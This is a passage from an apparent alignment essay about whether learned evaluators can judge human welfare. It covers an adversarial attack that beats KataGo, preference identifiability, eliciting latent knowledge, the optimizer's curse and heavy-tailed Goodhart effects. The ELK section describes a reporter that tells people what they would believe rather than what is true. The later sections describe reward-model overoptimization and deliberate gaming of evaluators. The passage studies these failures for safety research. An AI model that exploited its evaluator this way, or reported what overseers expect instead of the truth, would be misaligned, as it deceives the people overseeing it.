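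The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

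KataGo was superhuman on average but worse than an amateur on a particular kind of position. It had learned from games against itself, and because it never set this trap, it got little practice at escaping it. These positions were a distribution shift from its training games, which a test on ordinary games would hardly have revealed.

KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the attack already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack. The new attack needed more computing for each extra win, so they think that training KataGo on many more attack positions could plausibly make it take too much computing to exploit.

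*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

KataGo's judgements are still useful to professionals, who analyse their games with it. It misjudges the ring mainly when an opponent deliberately builds towards one. A planner searching for high scores can find futures that its evaluator misjudges in a similar way, even if the planner isn't designed to trick the evaluator.

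The researchers knew that KataGo's 99% estimate in the ring game was wrong because the game ended and KataGo lost. If a utility evaluator were 99% sure that a year in another city would be good for Marta, the year would not end in a win or loss that showed whether it was right.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to ordinary life than Go, and forecasts can still be scored if the questions are precise. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, one question was whether Greece would still be in the EU on June 1, 2012, which anyone could check on that date.

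The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In late 2014, one forecaster put the chance that Saudi Arabia would refuse to support cuts in oil production at 80%. It did refuse, so his score on the two-outcome version of the scale was

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the tournament's best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

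According to research Sotala cites, people's mental simulations can handle only about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. He expects AI to do better, because a computer model can track thousands of variables and an AI system could investigate many possible causes at once and combine the results.

By October 2025, language models had overtaken the general public's typical forecast on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, but they still trailed superforecasters. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A straight-line projection showed the models catching up around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already have closed. Even so, forecasting supports the premise less strongly than Go,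 where machines passed the best people years ago.

If machines became the best forecasters, this would mostly improve the world model. A perfect forecaster could predict that Marta's new office will close after 14 months, that her father will recover by the spring and that two of her friends will move away, but these predictions wouldn't show her which future is best.

One way to turn the second question into the first is to ask the forecaster what Marta will answer in a year when a researcher asks how satisfied she is with her life, from 0 to 10. That question has a checkable answer, and a machine might well predict it better than Marta does. The score would then be as good a guide to her welfare as her answer is. The time horizon is also a problem. Sotala notes that geopolitical forecasts fall towards chance at three to five years, and a choice like Marta's can matter for longer. Whether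 individual lives are more predictable than politics is a separate empirical question.

### Weather forecasters and counsellors

Sotala's broader argument is about when anyone, human or machine, can become an expert. He cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which sorted professions by whether experience makes people good at them. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while clinical psychologists, counsellors, parole officers and personnel selectors perform badly. Many people in the second group spend their careers judging how other people's lives will go.

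The explanation is mostly feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, and the task is much the same each time, so one day's lesson applies to the next. A counsellor may never find out whether the advice was good, and the next client has a different problem. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied expert intuition, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains cues with a stable relationship to what happens next and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

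Go meets these conditions about as well as anything could. Sotala adds that a program can simulate Go perfectly because the rules define it completely, so it can produce its own practice and feedback. A program that simulates people can only produce behaviour that its current model already predicts, so it needs outside data to find out where the model is wrong.

He doesn't think this is fatal. People have recorded an enormous amount of social life online, and a system can test its predictions against those records without waiting for new events. Whether a field is predictable also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and Sotala points out that even fairly crude programs can find patterns in people's Facebook activity that human experts would probably miss.

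This is a good argument about predicting what people will do, but a much weaker one about judging utility, because the records show what people did and what they said about it, and only occasionally how things turned out for them. A Go program can also return to the same position and try a different move, but people can't go back and make a different choice in their lives.

AlphaGo was trained on 30 million labelled positions. To collect as many labelled years, researchers would have to follow 30 million people for a year. A model already trained on a lot of information about people would need far fewer, but each label would still take a year to collect.

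How serious this is depends on the target. If the target is choice, feedback is quick and plentiful, because Marta will decide within weeks and anyone can record what she picks. But then her own judgement is the right answer, so no model can improve on it. A model has a better chance of beating her if the target is experienced well-being, because her reports a year later can show that her choice was a mistake, and the model could learn from many such mistakes. If the target is reflective endorsement, there is hardly any feedback.

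## Theory: what human choices reveal about human utility

Data on human choices are plentiful, but developers who want an evaluator to recognise bad choices have to infer what is good for people from what they choose. More data may not help, because very different utility functions can produce exactly the same choices. Researchers treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether any amount of data can single out one utility function.

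### Cake and salad

Suppose Marta's canteen offers cake or salad every day, and she picks the cake 70% of the time. The usual model of her choice is the Bradley-Terry formula with one more number in it, the rationality parameter β:

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(cake) − U(salad))))

Let U stand for how good each dish is for Marta in her own considered judgement. If β is large, she nearly always picks the better dish. If it is zero, she picks at random, and if it is negative, she tends to pick the worse one. Solving for a 70% share gives

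β × (U(cake) − U(salad)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

| β | U(cake) − U(salad) | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | Cake is slightly better and she is fairly reliable |
| 1 | 0.85 | Cake is better |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | Cake is far better and she is very erratic |
| −1 | −0.85 | Salad is better and she tends to choose badly |

Every row fits perfectly. Ten thousand more lunches might show that the true share is 69%, but they wouldn't rule out any of the rows.

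People who train reward models usually avoid the question by fixing β at 1. Fixing it at 2 would halve every score without changing any ranking, but fixing it at −1 would reverse every ranking. Hardly anyone has a negative β for every kind of choice. But Marta could easily have a positive β for shoes and a negative one for cake, if she is trying to give up sugar and always reaches the counter hungry. Because she usually chooses the cake, a model with a single positive β would wrongly score it above going without.

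### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version. They assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. The observer only has to split the policy into a utility function and a decision procedure, which contains all her biases and errors and turns the utility function into actions.

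Any utility function can fit a person's choices, because one possible decision procedure ignores the utility function and outputs those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to add that, whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some utility function that fits those choices.

This isn't very surprising, since the theorem assumes nothing about people. Scientists always have endless explanations for the same data, and they normally choose a simple one. The surprise in the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. The argument goes roughly like this:

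1. Measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. Anyone who has an explanation that fits can recover the policy from it, by running the decision procedure on the utility function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
3. Some absurd explanations consist of that program plus a few lines. Perhaps Marta wants nothing and just acts as she does. Perhaps she wants exactly whatever she does at each moment, and always succeeds. Perhaps she wants the reverse, and always fails. These are about as simple as an explanation can be.
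4. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, so it is longer.

They argue for the last step without proving it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person would need to include many such details. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake, and one person's answer can depend on the order of the questions. An observer who knows only the policy cannot determine what counts as a mistake.

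The reversed explanation doesn't depend on this step. We can build it from any sensible account of Marta by putting one minus sign in front of her utility function and another in front of her decision procedure. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is only a few characters longer.

One weakness of the result is that it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is one character long, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. But they also show that counting a program's running time wouldn't make the inference work.

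Opposite utility functions can fit the behaviour of a sensible person too, which answers the common objection that nobody reliably does the opposite of what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, which make it almost certain that Bob doesn't have four tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win big, and be going by his manner, which suggests that he does. She acts rationally on her beliefs in both explanations, but the two utility functions are exact negatives of each other.

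### Predicting a person perfectly

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, had made a similar point earlier in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem, which he thought was wide open, is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

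A perfectly accurate model of Marta would repeat her mistakes, just as Hibbard's simulated people would. To do better than she does, an evaluator needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to copy. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Standard training can't find it either, because it rewards accurate predictions of her behaviour, including her mistakes.

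One response is to use the table's entry for what Marta would say after a month spent reading about all three of her futures. This is close to what reflective endorsement means, and it would remove the need for a catalogue of her biases. But the table also lists what she would say after a month with a persuasive recruiter, or after a month of guilt about her father. Someone has to decide which month counts as good reflection. That seems easier than cataloguing every human error, but it is the same kind of decision, and it can't be derived from the table.

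### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation could supply. People must already use such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and they often agree.

Economists mostly assume that people are rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences from sequences of choices. These methods assume that people maximise expected utility given their beliefs, and that apparent randomness comes from influences the observer can't see. One study it describes used Danes' car purchases to estimate what they want from cars, then predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher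 one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. "Better off" is judged by the inferred preferences, so if people systematically buy the wrong car, the estimate of their welfare includes that error.

In narrow domains the assumption can work well. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, rather than designing a city. According to Rawat and Rust, a model with 360 million parameters has since learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers take routes like these often and soon find out how long each trip took.

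Another option is to assume that people are doing their best with limited time and attention, a view called resource rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning, so the model can treat Marta's usual cake as weak evidence about what she wants and give more weight to choices she thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues took this approach earlier, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modelled people as planners who search only a little way ahead, which lets a program infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. The approach rules out the reversed explanation because it assumes that people are trying to get what they want. That is plausible, but it is still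 an assumption, and it doesn't determine exactly how much effort each decision deserved.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β to the situation, lowering it for comparisons where a cognitive bias has probably distorted the answer. If two outcomes currently have equal scores, a comparison with β = 0.1 pushes the scores apart a tenth as hard as one with β = 1, so suspect answers count for less. This helps if good answers outnumber bad ones. It can't recover the truth where nearly everyone makes the same mistake, because that would take a negative β. Somebody also still has to identify the suspect comparisons.

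Other researchers estimate preferences and errors together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with language models as the subjects. They gave the models 24 different personas and had them play three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. Their statistical model has weights for what a player values, such as its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. It also has parameters for how the player goes wrong:

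- how steeply it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one step ahead
- how precisely it picks the best action
- how much it tends to repeat itself
- how often it acts at random

A model that fitted everything together predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed optimal play. A model fitted to one game also had some success in predicting choices in the others, while preferences measured by standard questionnaire-style tasks didn't consistently predict them.

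A model can predict choices well and still separate values from errors incorrectly, since the reversed explanation would predict every game equally well. The personas provide a better check, because Abels and colleagues had told each player what to value. The inferred weights broadly matched those instructions, with some exceptions. This check can't be done on people, because they have no written list of values to compare with the inferred weights.

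*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, shows mathematically that even a very simple bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and she misperceives some of the results. Suppose an option really succeeds half the time, and she recognises 90% of its successes but mistakes 30% of its failures for successes. She then sees it succeed 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, whose option really does succeed 60% of the time, would behave identically, so an observer who sees only their actions can do no better than guess which user is which.

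Interfering can sometimes reveal a bias. If the user has confirmation bias and explains away the failures of options she already believes in, the observer can make her favourite option fail many times in a row. She will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. This test doesn't detect every fixed bias, because a user who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure will react to forced failures exactly as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether watching without interfering could reveal confirmation bias. An evaluator that could see how Marta's choices turned out would be in a much better position than their observer, but she is unlikely to let anyone sabotage her job to test her for bias.

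### Which ambiguities matter to a planner

Even if developers use a correct model of human error, the data may still fit several utility functions. This matters only if those functions lead a planner to different decisions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies what various kinds of data leave undetermined, even when the amount of data is infinite. The paper uses "reward" for the utility of a single step. Rewards are added up over a course of events, with later steps counting for less.

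Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Attach any number Φ to each state of the world and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount applied to each later step. Summed over an endless course of events, the extra terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. This shifts the value of every course of action from that state by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. A planner therefore doesn't need to know Φ, which choices can't reveal. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for planning in the same environment the data came from.

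Rankings without noise reveal the order of a person's utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose Marta ranks a good year above a middling one and a middling one above a bad one. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 3, 1 and 0. An even gamble between a good and a bad year is worth 1.5 under both, so she should prefer a certain middling year under the first set of scores and the gamble under the second. Noisy answers are more informative, because under the logistic model the size of a gap can be calculated from how often a person's answers to the same question differ. This depends on the noise having the distribution the model assumes. Someone who always eats cake on weekdays and salad at weekends picks cake 71% of the time without making any errors, but the formula would still give a gap of about 0.9.

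The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a transfer like Marta's leads to a good team half the time and a bad team otherwise, and the observer sees only whether people accept it. One utility function scores the good team 3 and the bad team −1. A perverse one reverses those scores. Both give the transfer an average of 1, so both predict the same decisions. If the firm then changes its policy so that 90% of transfers lead to good teams, the average becomes 2.6 under the sensible function and −0.6 under the perverse one. Skalse and colleagues prove that a function learned from data like these could assign any value to an action whose consequences have changed.

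The remedy in this toy case is to ask people directly whether they would prefer the good team. Developers usually train evaluators on comparisons of specific outcomes, which narrow down people's utility far more than watching them act does. With unlimited data and logistic noise, comparisons of any possible stretches of events determine every reward except those for steps that can't happen in the training environment. But a planner with new powers could make some of those steps possible, and their rewards would still be unknown. The paper also notes that real people rarely follow the assumed noise model exactly.

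### What is true and what a person would believe

Comparisons like these assume that people can see what they are comparing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines cases in which they can't, such as the guarded diamond that people check only through a camera. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show. If its forecasts stay accurate even when a thief will tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

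Training could produce at least two different reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the prediction model represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree on training cases that people labelled correctly, so those labels can't separate them. If people were fooled in 100 of 10,000 cases, the simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,900, so training would favour the simulator.

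The same thing could happen to a utility evaluator. Suppose the world model predicts that Marta takes the promotion, that her father gets worse, and that he tells her on the phone every Sunday that he is fine. One evaluator scores the year by what would actually happen, and a second scores it by how it would look to somebody reading Marta's messages. If the labelers saw only the messages, the second will have higher pairwise accuracy, so a developer who picks the evaluator that best predicts human labels will wrongly pick the second.

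The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often. The three authors looked for worst cases, and counted a training method as a failure if they could think of one plausible way for it to go wrong. They also thought that a network might naturally learn direct translation, and saw many promising approaches that nobody had explored.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the difficulty goes beyond cameras, because most of what people value is out of their sight. Marta wants her father to be well, which is different from wanting to believe that he is. In the essay's main example, an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures from each. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but people notice mass graves in only a few of them, usually in a picture of a news broadcast, and give those a low rank. The AI may conclude that people want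 genocides kept out of the news.

Perfect rationality wouldn't solve this. A perfectly rational person acts on her best estimate of the facts, so her actions show what she does given that estimate. They reveal nothing about how she values things she can't affect. Marta may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, but none of her choices will ever show it. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, because an AI would have to predict the rest of a person's values from the small sample her behaviour shows.

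Another problem is that people's values refer to things as people understand them, and some of those things don't exist. If somebody wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, an AI that uses her picture of the world will make bad predictions, but her wish refers to nothing in a more accurate picture. Wentworth thinks many concepts are much easier to translate into an AI's picture of the world. Even an alien would probably notice the pattern that trees form, because looking at one tree tells you a lot about the next. One reply under the essay was that people have already had the experience of learning that something they valued wasn't real, and that an AI could learn how they would want to handle it. That seems right, but it again makes the target what people would endorse on reflection.

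### When no single scale exists

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumption made so far, that a correct utility function exists but is hard to find. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. They give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you would be at severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

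Philosophers often test for a gap in someone's preferences by making one option slightly better. Suppose Marta can't choose between the promotion and the year with her father. If the two had different scores for her, she would already prefer one. If they had equal scores, adding €500 a year to the promotion's salary should make her prefer the promotion. If she still can't choose after that, no assignment of a single number to each option can represent her view.

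Choice data don't show this. If a survey forces Marta and people like her to answer, they may split evenly, and the logistic formula will give a gap of zero, as it would if they didn't care. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behaviour can't show whether a person finds two options incommensurable, finds them equally good, or isn't sure. Adding an "incommensurable" button to the survey would help only if people could reliably tell which of these states they were in.

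Developers could give each future a range instead of a number, or a separate score for each value. If the promotion's range is 0.9 to 2.1 and the year of leave's is 0.2 to 1.6, the ranges overlap and the evaluator does not rank the two futures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and model how a person evaluates each option and weighs the values against each other, where she can, before deciding. They call the view they oppose *preferentist* because it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) supports their argument and adds that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

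Preferentists can reasonably reply that Marta, or a planner acting for her, has to do something next year, and that any choice will in practice rank one future above the others. Economists have also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality can be described by a utility function, but one of those axioms is that the person can compare every pair of options, which is the point in dispute. A better defence is that the single number is a useful approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* predicts that preference-based methods will remain important because behavioural data are so abundant. An incomplete ranking can also be written as a set of complete ones, so much of the mathematics would still apply, with several utility functions for Marta instead of one.

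Gaps like these also limit the sense in which a machine could judge better than a person. If Marta's promotion and her year of leave really are incommensurable, they have no right order, so an evaluator that always picks an order can't be more accurate about them than Marta is when she says she doesn't know.

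## Theory: what happens when an imperfect evaluator picks the best-scoring future

Even when futures do have a right order and an evaluator gets most of it right, the top-scoring future a planner picks can be expected to turn out worse than its score suggests. That future usually ranks first partly because the evaluator happened to overrate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. How much harm it does depends on what kinds of errors the evaluator makes.

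### The luckiest error

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, an analyst estimates three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, so the estimates are right on average. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to get 0.85 less than the estimate. Real differences between the options reduce this shortfall, though more slowly than the original paper claimed. When the options are spaced one unit apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and gets 0.54 less than the estimate on average, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper gave that shortfall as 0.22.

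Suppose a world model produces 1,000 futures for Marta. Each future's true value is its utility on whichever target the developers chose. These values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the best of the 1,000 is worth about 3.2. The evaluator scores each future as its true value plus an independent normal error.

If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 4.6, but its true value is about 2.3. If the standard deviation rises to 2, the winner's score rises to about 7.2 and its true value falls to about 1.4.

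To see where the 1.4 comes from, note that an error with a standard deviation of 2 has a variance of 4, so it behaves like the sum of four independent errors with a variance of 1 each. The score is then the sum of five quantities with the same distribution, and one of them is the true value. Someone who knows only the total has no reason to credit any of the five with more than the others, so the best guess for each is a fifth of the total. In general,

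expected true value = score × 1 / (1 + error variance)

The fraction is called the shrinkage factor. It is a half for the better judge and a fifth for the worse one.

The two judges have pairwise accuracies of 75% and 65%, and the more accurate one picks a future for Marta worth 0.9 more. Searching longer also helps. Among a million futures, the better judge's pick is worth about 3.4 and the worse judge's about 2.2. With errors like these, a learned evaluator that beats people on ordinary pairs also beats them when a planner searches many futures.

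Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy amounts to multiplying each score by its shrinkage factor. If every score is equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, so the planner picks the same future but has a more accurate estimate of its value. The remedy changes the decision only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar future scores 2 with an error variance of 1, and a strange one scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Shrinkage reduces the scores to 1.0 and 0.6, so the planner picks the familiar future.

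Companies already use corrections of this kind when they test many changes to a website and keep the ones that seem to work best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that one version, tried in simulations and at Meta, reduced the bias more than existing methods even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But a company can rerun a promising experiment, whereas correcting the score of a strange future requires knowing how noisy the evaluator is on futures that nobody has lived through.

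### Heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are very rarely large, but many other quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values far more often. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large. A future with a very high score is then most likely an ordinary one with an enormous error.

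A hypothetical machine scores 999 futures in 1,000 exactly right. It overrates the remaining one by at least 100, regardless of its true value, and the chance that such an error exceeds x is (100/x)² for x of at least 100. A quarter of these errors are above 200, and one in a hundred is above 1,000. The person it is compared with makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Given two random futures, the machine identifies the better one 99.9% of the time and the person 65% of the time. The table shows the average true value of the future that each would pick.

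| Futures searched | Machine's pick | Person's pick | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The machine chooses much better than people do among 100 futures, but worse among 1,000. A search of 10,000 almost certainly includes several overrated futures, and the planner picks the one with the biggest error, which is no better on average than a future chosen at random. A test on 1,000 ordinary pairs would include about two overrated futures and produce about one wrong answer, so most developers would be very pleased with the result.

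A person who occasionally misjudged a future as wildly as the learned evaluator would do just as badly, though no one could actually look through 10,000 futures. Pairwise accuracy therefore isn't enough to decide which judge a planner should use, because it measures how often a judge is wrong but not by how much.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same simple model, in which the score is the goal plus an error. They find only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become *negatively* correlated among the top scores. The machine in the table behaves this way, since its futures that score 3 are worth 3 and those that score 300 are worth about 0.

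*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. Suppose that the true value has a finite average, that the error is independent of it and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and that the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. Then, as the planner raises the score a future must reach, the expected true value of the futures that reach it falls back to the average of all futures.

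### A penalty for straying

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to keep it close to the model they started with, on the theory that the reward model is reliable there. They have the training maximise

average score − λ × KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, P(x) is the trained model's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model more often produces outputs that were rare in the original.

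This safeguard fails when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. Imagine a system that originally produces futures at random, with the machine above as its evaluator. One future in 100,000 has an error above 1,000. If training makes these futures turn up once in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the average score rises by about 2, with a KL divergence of only 0.004. Raising the average *true* value by 2, by shifting the whole distribution upwards, takes a KL divergence of 2, which is about 550 times as much. Larger errors widen this gap. If futures with an error above a million turn up once in a million, the average score again rises by about 2, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00001.

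Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the original system's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit, some system beats the target while staying within the limit. If true values are light-tailed, the true value such a system achieves approaches a level no higher than the original's as the KL limit approaches zero. The proof assumes that each action leads to one definite next state and that the score depends only on the final state. Both assumptions hold for a language model that writes a text word by word and gets a score at the end. The errors don't have to be independent of the true values.

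The theorem guarantees that such systems exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely push the score and the KL divergence up together. They also prove that if errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and scores have a continuous distribution, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

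Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which kind of error they have. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible texts.

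Light tails are apparently not enough to make these models safe to optimise, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured true quality falling as training pushed the score up. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors depend on the true values. In their example, an evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad futures, but has a large normal error on ordinary ones, those worth between −1 and 1. Hard search then picks an ordinary future with a large positive error over an excellent one that was scored correctly, so the winner is worth at most 1.

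An obvious fix is to cap the scores, say at 4. To raise its average score by 2, a trained system would then have to produce overrated futures half the time, at a KL divergence of about 2.8, which is more than a real improvement of the same size would require. The cap helps much less with a planner that picks the top-scoring future, because an overrated future still scores 4, while the best of 1,000 futures that aren't overrated scores about 3.2. Caps can also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would no longer have an incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

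### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimiser's curse again, as when the top-scoring future among Marta's 1,000 turns out to be worth half its score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it can't be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes. These claims are compatible because Bayesian shrinkage corrects the planner's expectations but can't identify which of two futures with equally noisy scores was the lucky one.

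*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the search reaches futures unlike those the evaluator was trained on. Suppose h hours a week with friends are worth h − h²/40 to Marta, and the training data cover only people who spend up to five hours. A straight line fits those data to within about 0.1. To maximize the score on that line, the planner fills Marta's week with 80 hours of company. The evaluator scores this at about 70, but its actual value to her is −80. Better accuracy on ordinary weeks would hardly help, because almost any curve is nearly straight over a short enough range.

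Leaving something valuable out of the evaluator has a similar effect, even without noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a world whose value is the sum of its happiness x and its beauty y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best available world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.6. An evaluator that measures only happiness will lead a planner from a world with 3 of each, worth 6, to one worth 4.25, all of it happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, in a theorem Neth discusses, that maximising such a score drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level if the features compete for resources.

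That sounds like the old argument that value is fragile, but Neth points out that the theorem doesn't show that the outcome is worse than the starting point. A planner that starts with 2 of each, worth 4, ends up slightly better off at 4.25. How bad the outcome gets depends on how low the neglected feature can go. The example also partly supports Grace's reply that learned models tend to make small errors everywhere and seldom drop a whole component. If the evaluator includes beauty but counts happiness double, the planner picks a world worth about 6.5, only slightly below the best.

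*Causal* Goodhart happens when the planner's action breaks the link between the score and what it stood for. An evaluator might learn, correctly, that people whose years go well send more cheerful messages. A planner could then give Marta a phone that writes cheerful messages for her. Gao and colleagues describe a version for chatbots. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, so a reward model learns to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. More records of the same kind would only confirm the link, because it holds when nobody interferes.

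*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with different goals. If Marta's firm learns that the evaluator gives high scores to jobs with mentoring, it can put the word in every job description. Unlike random noise, this error gets worse the more people rely on the evaluator, because gaming it becomes more profitable. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to capture this effect, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

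### Searching less hard

If picking the top-scoring option causes trouble, a planner could settle for a good one instead. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a precise version of this idea called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary options, such as the things people in Marta's position tend to do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top share q, for example the top 1%.

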